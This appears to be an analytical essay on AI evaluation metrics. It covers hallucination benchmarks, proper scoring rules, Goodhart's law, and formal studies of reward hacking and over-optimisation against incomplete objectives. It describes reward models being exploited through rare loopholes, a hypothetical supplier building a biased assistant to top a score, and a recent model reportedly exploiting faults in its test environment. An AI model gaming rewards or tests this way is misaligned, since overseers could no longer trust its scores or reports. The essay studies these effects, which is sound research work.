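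Accuracy and the net score sometimes have different leaders. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic led the net score because its models hallucinated less. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place on both measures, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54.

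The page also gives a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. From these figures, we can work out roughly how often each model was right and wrong. The table adds Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate on the original questions, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

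| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (original questions) | 54% | 40% | 6% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but about four times as many wrong ones. Their ranking reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 50% of the credit for a right one, whereas the ranking of the two older OpenAI models reverses at 4%. A researcher who checks every answer could reasonably go by accuracy and choose Claude Fable 5.1, but someone who can't check would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

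Accuracy also doesn't reflect most of the progress between the two Gemini models, since it rose by only about five points while the share of wrong answers fell from about 40% to 5%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version. According to The Decoder, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero in late 2025, and the highest score was 13.

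The benchmark's public questions could have leaked into training data, but any leak doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Ranking by hallucination rate alone would leave out knowledge instead, because a model can get a low rate by refusing almost everything. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

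### Predicting numbers from tables

The same omission occurs outside chatbots, in the evaluation of tabular models, which learn from rows of data to predict, for example, the price of a house from its size and location. Many of these models produce a full probability distribution over prices. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) point out in *ScoringBench* that the leading benchmarks still judge them almost entirely by single predicted values, using measures such as root mean squared error. These measures give a model no credit for accurately estimating how uncertain its prediction is.

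Suppose two models both predict a price of £300,000 and describe their uncertainty with a bell curve. Model N has a narrow curve with a standard deviation of £10,000, and model W has a wide one with a standard deviation of £50,000. Any measure based only on the predicted price gives them the same score. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule, can give them different scores. It is a penalty, so lower is better.

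| Actual price | Error in the predicted price (both models) | Penalty for N | Penalty for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| £310,000 | £10,000 | £6,000 | £12,500 |
| £400,000 | £100,000 | £94,400 | £72,600 |

N does better when its confidence is justified, and W does better when the prediction is far off. Over many houses, the model whose stated uncertainty better matches the real errors will have the lower penalty.

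ScoringBench applies point measures and a range of proper scoring rules to the same predictions on 101 datasets. Landsgesell and colleagues found that the ranking of models depends on the rule, and that models with good point predictions can rank lower when the rule scores the whole predicted distribution. This is expected if the models differ in how well they judge uncertainty.

The size of the effect is less clear. Many of the 51 ranked models are versions of one model that the researchers trained further with different scoring rules, and models this similar can change places because of tiny differences. On the continuous ranked probability score, the original version has an average rank of 18.2 and one retrained version has an average rank of 11.1, but the leading models differ negligibly by the researchers' own measure. A change of several places in this ranking may make little difference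 to someone who uses the predictions.

As with the coding benchmarks, some scoring rules disagree because they use different weights, not because one of them omits a competence. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings from two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, had a correlation of only 0.15. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster very heavily for giving almost no chance to something that then happens.

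Landsgesell and colleagues also make an argument close to the one for open rubrics. They cite the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, who holds that asking for a forecast is meaningful only if the forecaster knows how it will be scored. For example, the best single number to report is the mean of the distribution under squared error but the median under absolute error. Landsgesell and colleagues extend this to forecasts of whole distributions, because a model trained on limited data has to be more accurate in some parts of the distribution than in others.

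For house prices, as for chatbots, measuring only calibration has the opposite problem to measuring only accuracy. A model that gave every house the same wide distribution, matching the spread of all prices, could be perfectly calibrated, but a buyer would learn nothing from it about any particular house. Proper scoring rules avoid both problems because they reward distributions that are narrow as well as reliable.

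### Does scoring explain why models still hallucinate?

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy ranks models badly and also helps explain why hallucination persists. A language model first learns to predict text, and they prove under simplified assumptions that this produces errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but they argue that this training only partly succeeds because developers choose methods and models by scores that reward guessing.

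The dominance proof and the survey of benchmarks show that the incentive exists, and the test with four models shows that this incentive can count against a method that works. None of this is direct evidence of how developers decide. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that benchmark can't have been decisive. Errors also fell sharply between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon while many benchmarks still counted only right answers.

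That decline may even support the argument, since it came after AA-Omniscience had begun to penalise errors on a public leaderboard. Anthropic also used a net score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. But models improved in many other ways over the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline came from new scores and how much from better methods.

The poor results at stated penalties of 3 and 9 are ambiguous too. Perhaps the models couldn't tell which of their answers were unreliable, and better scoring would reveal that weakness but not fix it. Or perhaps years of training and selection on accuracy had taught them to answer regardless. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and its explanation places much of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole industry shares. They have published their code, so others can check the measurements,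 but repeating the experiments wouldn't show what caused the models' overconfidence. A more direct test would be to train copies of the same model with and without credit for abstaining and compare how often they guess.

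## Goodhart's law: what happens when systems are selected by the score

The argument that accuracy scores sustain hallucination is a special case of Goodhart's law. Selecting systems by a measure that leaves out a competence can improve them less than a better measure would, or even make them worse, depending on how people select and which systems are available.

### Three versions of the law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that around 1970 he helped find a stable relation between the amount of money in the UK economy, people's incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending. But in 1972 and 1973 the amount of money grew far faster than the relation predicted.

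Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of policy. Banks that were now free to compete raised interest on deposits so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relation for a narrower measure of money held up. Similar relations failed in most developed countries at the time, and the central bank's preferred measure almost always failed worst.

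Goodhart put this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper. In the usual quotation, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His own later version is specifically about governments and leaves out "tend".

The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

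According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart, and independently. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

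Goodhart claims that a statistical relation will break down, and Strathern claims that a measure will stop being informative. Both claims could be true even if the thing people care about stays the same or improves. Only Campbell claims that the activity being measured suffers.

### Picking the best of many candidates

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the regressional case, people choose systems with high scores. Because the score doesn't match true value exactly, they select partly for true value and partly for the difference between the score and true value.

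Suppose that a candidate's true value is V = X + Y, where X and Y are two competences, and the score is X. Across the candidates, X and Y are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest X, which is 2.51 on average. Because Y is independent of X, the winner's Y is 0 on average, so its expected true value is also 2.51.

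If the developer could select on V directly, the result would be better. V has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2 and the best candidate's expected value would be 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Each competence would contribute about 1.77 of that.

| Number of candidates | Expected value when selecting on X | Expected value when selecting on V | Gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 0.64 |
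| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 1.60 |

Testing more candidates always helps, but the loss from leaving a competence out of the score grows with the number tested. Under these assumptions, an office that picked the best of 100 assistants by task completion would get one that is only average at staying within instructions, which is worse than it could have had but no worse than a random pick.

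This result depends on how the two competences are related. If their correlation is r, the winner averages 2.51r on Y, the omitted competence, and its expected value is 2.51(1 + r). With r = −0.5, the expected value falls to 1.25. If Y also counts twice as much as the scored competence, and r is −0.8, the expected value is 2.51 × (1 − 1.6), or −1.50. The developer would then do better to pick a candidate at random, and testing more candidates would make the result worse.

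Manheim and Garrabrant treat omission as one form of "ignored additional cause". If the missing factor behaves like ordinary random error, it increases the regressional effect. If it doesn't, for example because its influence is nonlinear, the problem becomes extremal.

### Is the regressional case really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the four categories, argues that the regressional case is too obvious to be called Goodhart's law, because anyone who can't measure something perfectly won't select for it perfectly. A team that chooses basketball players by height won't get the best player, but if seven-foot players are better on average than those who are 6'3", height is as good a measure at the top as it was before. The post argues for reserving the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

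In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relation between the goal and the proxy to collapse. They consider the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because no inexact metric can avoid it. In a comment on the post, Manheim adds that their paper makes a clearer connection to a pattern called "tails come apart", in which the people who are best at one quality are usually not the best at another, even when the two are strongly correlated. The post concedes that this pattern may be surprising enough to count.

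The example with 100 candidates gives each side some support. The correlation between X and V falls from 0.71 among all candidates to 0.30 among the top 1% by X. But an extra point of X still predicts an extra point of V on average, at the top as everywhere else.

The objection is the stronger argument for practical purposes. A developer who faces only the regressional effect should keep choosing the highest scorer and look for a better score. The other three mechanisms can make it right to stop selecting, or to stop trusting the score at all. People who use one name for all four may abandon selection that still works.

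### When the limits of what is possible decide the winner

In the extremal case, selection leads to systems so unlike the ones people have observed that the old relation between score and value no longer holds. Suppose that among ordinary assistants, those that complete more tasks also stay within instructions more reliably, because better models are better at both. But no assistant can be perfect at both, and the possible combinations satisfy

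X² + Y² ≤ 100².

Well inside this limit, choosing systems with a higher X tends to raise Y too. At the limit, developers can raise X further only by giving up some Y. The table shows what happens there if true value is the average of X and Y.

| Task completion (X) | Highest possible Y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 80 | 60 | 70.0 |
| 90 | 43.6 | 66.8 |
| 95 | 31.2 | 63.1 |
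| 99 | 14.1 | 56.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

Starting from the balanced assistant, the first nine points gained in completion lower true value by less than one point, but the last point gained lowers it by more than six. A developer who looked only at completion would see steady progress all the way down the table.

The circular limit is invented, and a real one could be gentler or harsher. A theorem on incomplete objectives gives more general conditions for this kind of decline. The correlation that developers measured among ordinary assistants doesn't rule out such a decline, because those assistants are well inside the limit.

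Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal cases into two kinds. In the first, people simplify the relation between the score and the goal by leaving out something that hardly mattered in the range they observed. In the second, the relation itself changes at some point. For instance, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. An evaluator could make the first mistake by leaving out a competence that all current systems have in roughly equal amounts, and then selecting until the systems differ in it.

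### Changing the systems, or dealing with suppliers who know the score

The causal case arises when people intervene to raise the score instead of choosing among existing systems. Suppose that task completion and staying within instructions have a correlation of 0.8 across models, entirely because general ability improves both. A buyer who chooses a model one standard deviation better at completing tasks can expect it to be 0.8 standard deviations better at staying within instructions. But if a developer gives an existing model extra practice at completing tasks, it may improve by one standard deviation at that and not improve at staying within instructions. If the real goal is the sum of the two competences (V = X + Y), the buyer can expect a gain of 1.8, while the developer gets 1.0.

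The developer therefore still gains, but less than one would expect from the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but the correlation between them is likely to be lower than before. Goodhart's account of 1972 and 1973 also fits the causal case, since the Bank's own policy change altered the reasons the money supply grew.

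Choosing among finished systems avoids the causal problem, because nobody has intervened, but not the adversarial one, in which someone else with a different goal exploits the score.

Suppose an office scores assistants by task completion and leaves out impartial advice. A supplier wants to sell paid add-ons, so it builds a strong assistant that recommends them at every opportunity and a weaker one that doesn't. Completion and impartiality may have been unrelated in earlier products, but now the highest scorer is biased, and the office picks it. The supplier has linked its own goal to the office's score without altering the score or lying. Manheim and Garrabrant find this same structure in Campbell's law.

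The cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. An incentive can backfire in the same way with AI suppliers, who may also put less effort into whatever a buyer doesn't score.

An office could make this harder by keeping its scoring rule secret. That conflicts with the case for open rubrics, but the office could still tell the model how errors count and add a check for biased advice without telling suppliers about the check.

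### Rare but enormous errors

How far selection can go before it stops helping also depends on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and study how M and G are related among the candidates with the highest M. Most of their theorems assume that ξ is independent of G.

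The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very fast in a normal distribution but slowly in a power-law distribution, whose tail is therefore called heavy. The largest of many draws from a power-law distribution can be far larger than the rest.

| True value | Error | Effect of selecting ever more strongly |
|---|---|---|
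| Normal | Normal | Value keeps rising, though its correlation with the measure among top candidates slowly shrinks toward zero |
| Evenly spread between two limits | Exponential | Value rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread between two limits | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to the level without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than value | Correlation among top candidates approaches 1 |
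| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than value | Correlation among top candidates becomes negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further selection is useless, and strong Goodhart when it does harm. The reason for the harm is a property of power laws: the larger an error already is, the further it can be expected to exceed any bar it has cleared. If the error's density falls as x to the power −β, a candidate with true value g that clears a high bar m has an expected measure of

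m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

Among candidates that clear the bar, the average score on the measure falls as the true value g rises. With β = 3.5 and a bar of 10, those with a true value of 0 average 16.7, while those with a true value of 1 average 16. The worse candidates needed a larger error to clear the bar, and the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, even an excellent measure may be safe only for mild selection. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, picking a group smaller than the top 49% could be counterproductive, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal-distribution example above, picking one candidate in a hundred was worthwhile at a correlation of 0.71.

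El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users come to like whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best had a true value of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986. The gap is due in large part to the formula for satisfaction, which makes a perfect recommendation worth 100,000 and one that is slightly off worth far less. They don't consider the simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

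### What the tail results mean for an omitted competence

These theorems don't carry over directly to a score that leaves out a competence. If the score is X and true value is X + Y, the error is −Y, which tends to be low when true value is high, so the error is not independent of true value. If X and Y are independent and Y has a finite average, a candidate's expected true value is its X plus the average Y. Selecting on X then raises expected true value, however heavy the tail of Y is.

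Light tails don't guarantee safety either. In the example with the circular limit, every score and true value lies between 0 and 100, so neither has a heavy tail, but selection still lowers true value by up to 20 points. The effect of an omission depends on whether Y falls as X becomes extreme.

One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems allows the error to depend on the goal. They construct a case where the error averages zero at every level of true value, but the worst candidates have the most extreme errors. As selection gets stronger, it picks worse and worse candidates, without limit. Leaving a competence out of the score could have a similar effect if the assistants with the most extreme completion figures were the ones that ignore every restriction, but the theorem proves only that such cases are possible.

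The tail results are more relevant to loopholes in a grader, which occasionally give a bad output an enormous score. Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward. It can when the errors are light-tailed, because relaxing the penalty then makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

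A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that one output in a million exploits a loophole and earns a reward of 1,000, and that training makes such outputs as common as one in a hundred. The average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only about

0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08,

because 99% of the outputs are the same as before. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4. The penalty therefore limits ordinary improvement much more than it limits use of the loophole.

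Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of real reward models by searching for outputs with very high rewards, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in the real world.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go much further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because developers can't show that the gap between their objective and their intentions meets the narrow conditions for a better outcome. Since nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to make outcomes worse, they call for a limit on it.

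Their argument shows that developers have no guarantee against harm, but not that harm is likely. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence that harm isn't the default, at least for those reward models. When the missing factor is a known competence, developers can also measure it separately during training and stop when true value begins to fall, so they don't have to predict that point in advance.

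### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers often call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't want. Two formal definitions of reward hacking compare policies, meaning ways for a system to behave, but give different results for an incomplete score.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. One such pair of policies is enough to make an incomplete score hackable, even if training never leads from one to the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues also prove that when all stochastic policies are available, and neither reward gives every policy the same expected value, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. By this standard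 almost every proxy is hackable, including many that do no harm in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) instead defines reward hacking by its result. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy is correlated with the true reward under a starting policy, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. Training on an incomplete score therefore meets this definition only if it leaves the system worse, by the true reward, than it was before.

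Assistant C from the office example shows the difference. Before training, it had 60 for completion, 80 for staying within instructions, and a true value of 70. Its completion rose to 75 in training.

| Staying within instructions after training | True value | Hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define it | Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77.5 | Yes | No |
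| 70 | 72.5 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 62.5 | Yes | Yes, if score and value were correlated at the start |

The third column is the same throughout because the worst outcome was available in every case. In the second row, C has lost 10 points of the omitted competence. The result-based definition misses this loss because C is still better overall than when it started, so the change would not count as reward hacking.

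### Curves from reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human preferences, and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's outputs.

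As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When they picked the best of n outputs, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. This peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice that. For the best of n outputs, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 gives a d of about 1.9. With reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d). Larger proxy models and more training data generally gave better results.

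More selection always helped in the best-of-100 example with two independent competences, but here the curve turns down, so the errors of those proxy models were not of the harmless regressional kind. The experiments used models that are several generations old, though, so their values of α and β are weak evidence about current ones. The later tail measurements by Kwa and colleagues concern a different property and do not confirm or replace the old curves. METR's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a recent model exploits faults in its test environment, but they do not show how true value changes as optimisation increases.

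Gao and colleagues could see the decline only because they had a second score to compare with the first. Their gold model stood in for people, and a competence that it did not measure would have been missing from both scores. The curves would have looked the same whether training had improved that competence or destroyed it.

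## When optimising an incomplete objective makes the real goal worse

When a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a problem, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

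*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, links the remark to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. When the objective is a weighted sum and the possible choices form a region bounded by straight lines, at least one corner is a best choice, provided that a best choice and a corner exist. Suppose task completion X and staying within instructions Y are each at least 0 and add up to at most 100. The choice with the highest X is the corner where X is 100 and Y is 0.

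The word "often" in Russell's remark matters because the harm depends on whether the scored and unscored variables compete. If the only limits were that X and Y could each be at most 100, X could reach its maximum at any value of Y, so optimising X would give no reason to lower Y.

### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something a person values. For a developer training an assistant, the attributes could be the assistant's competences. True value V is a continuous function of all L attributes and rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same.

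A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Improving any attribute therefore uses up some of a shared resource, such as training time. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The score depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of them. An optimisation process moves through feasible states until the score is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route or the method, so their results apply equally to slow and fast processes.

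Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose the process has settled on a state where some unscored attribute Y is above its minimum.

1. Lower Y slightly, keeping it above its minimum. The score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on Y.
2. The new state uses less of the resource, because C rises with every attribute. Some of the resource is now spare.
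3. Raise a scored attribute X by an amount small enough to fit within what is spare. Such an amount exists because C is continuous.
4. The score is now higher than before, because it rises with X.

But the process settles only where no feasible state has a higher score, so the supposition is false and Y must be at its minimum.

This proof does not use true value, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers correlated proxies. If people care only about x and the score is y, optimising y drives x to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. This is one explanation for why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

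The proof is short because the assumptions are strong. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, wrote that the assumption that everything rises with every attribute was "doing a lot of work". In the reviewer's paraphrase, if moving in one direction always allows gains in others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. The reviewer also considered the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem.

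### An example from content recommendation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of scored attributes, and each eventually left true value lower than at the start.

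To see why, suppose that the platform starts with 1 for each scored attribute and 7 for each unscored one, that the members of each pair stay equal, and that no attribute can fall below 0.

| Each scored attribute | Each unscored attribute | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real, because the platform had neglected revenue and engagement quality. By the end, raising the score by another 0.14 lowers diversity and well-being by 2 points.

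The final state has a true value of 14.1 whichever two attributes the designers score, because the formulas treat all four alike. Optimising any pair therefore does harm if the platform starts above 14.1, but not if it starts below. The finding that every pair does harm thus depends on a fairly good starting point, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one by imagining a platform that starts with high diversity and well-being. The example illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence about real platforms, which may trade off these attributes quite differently.

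### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that having every unscored attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, and their second theorem identifies when it is. They call optimisation u-costly if, in the long run, it lowers true value to u or below.

The theorem is about the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true value of at least u. If this set is compact for every u, then for any incomplete score, any unscored attribute and any u, optimisation is u-costly once that attribute's lower bound is low enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, this result fails for at least one incomplete score.

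A compact set contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So the condition means, roughly, that going far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or brings the true value below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ignore the lower bounds for this test.

The proof that compactness leads to harm resembles the proof of the first theorem. It starts with the set of feasible states whose true value is at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest score. If some unscored attribute can be lowered further from there, lowering it frees resources for a scored attribute and gives a feasible state with a higher score. That state's true value must be below u, since no state in the set scores as high. A process that keeps raising the score eventually passes the highest score in the set, and from then on true value is below u.

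Compactness is plausible when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or uses more resources than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. If every attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, and some further technical conditions hold, then the sets are compact. Trades that were worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile.

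Neth gives an example without compactness. Let true value be x + 2y, with the constraint x + y ≤ 5. A unit of y uses as much of the resource as a unit of x but is always worth twice as much. A process that scores only y gives up x to get more y, as would someone who cared about true value. The state x = −196, y = 100 satisfies the constraint and still has a true value of 4, and one can keep lowering x and raising y forever.

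In the same example, the result depends on which attribute the score leaves out. If the score is x instead and the lower bound of y is b, the process ends at x = 5 − b and y = b. The true value there is 5 + b, which falls without limit as b decreases. So knowing that an objective is incomplete isn't enough to tell whether optimising it will do harm.

### Is it bad to minimise what the score leaves out?

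Neth restates the case against optimising an incomplete proxy as an argument with two premises. The first is that optimising the proxy drives all the unscored features to their minimum, and the second is that it is bad for them all to be there. It follows that optimising the proxy is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the first premise as their first theorem, so the argument depends on the second premise.

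Neth tests it on a case with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. True value is V = x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the resource constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires. The score depends only on feature x. The table shows how high x can go as feature y falls.

| y | Highest possible x | True value |
|---|---|---|
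| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first row is the best possible state, and the last is where optimising x ends. Whether optimising x lowers the true value depends on the starting state. Starting from (3, 3), it lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25, but starting from (2, 2), it raises the true value slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

The theorems don't determine the route between the start and the end, but suppose the process raises x alone for as long as resources allow and then starts to cut y. From (3, 3), true value rises from 6 to 6.58, falls back to 6 when y reaches 2, and then drops to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises to 6 and then falls. In the second case, the people who chose the score end up better off than when they started, but they lose most of what they had gained.

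### Two objections to compactness

The sets in this example are compact, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem applies, but it doesn't predict harm starting from (2, 2) because the harm depends on how low the unscored feature, y, can go. With a lower bound of 0 for y, true value ends at 4.25. With a lower bound of −1 it would end at 3.29, and with −10 at −5.68. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim that over-optimisation is guaranteed to occur eventually, but Neth objects that their theorem guarantees this only if the lower bounds are low enough, which they may not be in a given case.

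This is a serious limitation for scores given to AI systems. In the office example, both competences run from 0 to 100, so an assistant's true value can't fall below 0 however hard its developers optimise completion. The first theorem can still apply, but the scale rules out an "arbitrarily costly" outcome.

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes reasonable measures of value. If there is any limit to how bad things can get, every feasible state is at or above that limit. The set of these states is unbounded, and therefore not compact, because the resource constraint lets attributes fall indefinitely.

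For example, one could replace V = x + y with

V = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The new formula ranks every pair of states in the same order as the old one. Optimising x from (3, 3) still makes things worse, since true value falls from 0.998 to 0.986. But the sets are no longer compact, so the second theorem no longer applies to a case that has hardly changed. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to reject measures of value without limits, because they cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

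### Two conditions that replace it

Neth proposes two other conditions, both used with the first theorem. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one unscored feature above its minimum. Optimising the score leads to a state where all the unscored features are at their minimum, so under Minimal Balance that state can't have the highest true value.

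Minimal Balance holds in the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, because both features are 3.32 in the best state. It doesn't depend on the starting point, so it holds from either one. It therefore shows only that people end up worse off than they could have been, not that they end up worse off than before.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some unscored feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum has lower true value than the starting state. Optimisation takes the feature to its minimum, so true value must fall. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where true value is 6 and no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2).

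| Condition | What must be true | What follows for a process that settles |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Going far enough in any direction uses up the resources or brings true value below any chosen level | True value ends below any chosen level, if an unscored feature can go low enough |
| Minimal Balance | The best states need some of at least one unscored feature | The final state is not the best possible |
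| Actual Balance | Losing some unscored feature entirely would be worse than the start, whatever the gain elsewhere | The final state is worse than the start |

These conditions also require less of the measure of value. For Minimal Balance, it is enough to know which states are best. For Actual Balance, it is enough to know which of two states is better, so the two formulas for true value above lead to the same conclusion.

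Neth supports the conditions with the example of a university department that scores itself by how many papers it publishes. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it. Neth also compares features to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where a fair settlement doesn't leave anyone with nothing just because nobody spoke for them.

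The examples are persuasive, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If optimising the score will lose the unscored feature, and no gain in the score could compensate for that loss, there is little left to prove. The theorem supplies the first of these claims. The second is a judgement about the particular case, which someone who thinks the omitted competence matters little can reject.

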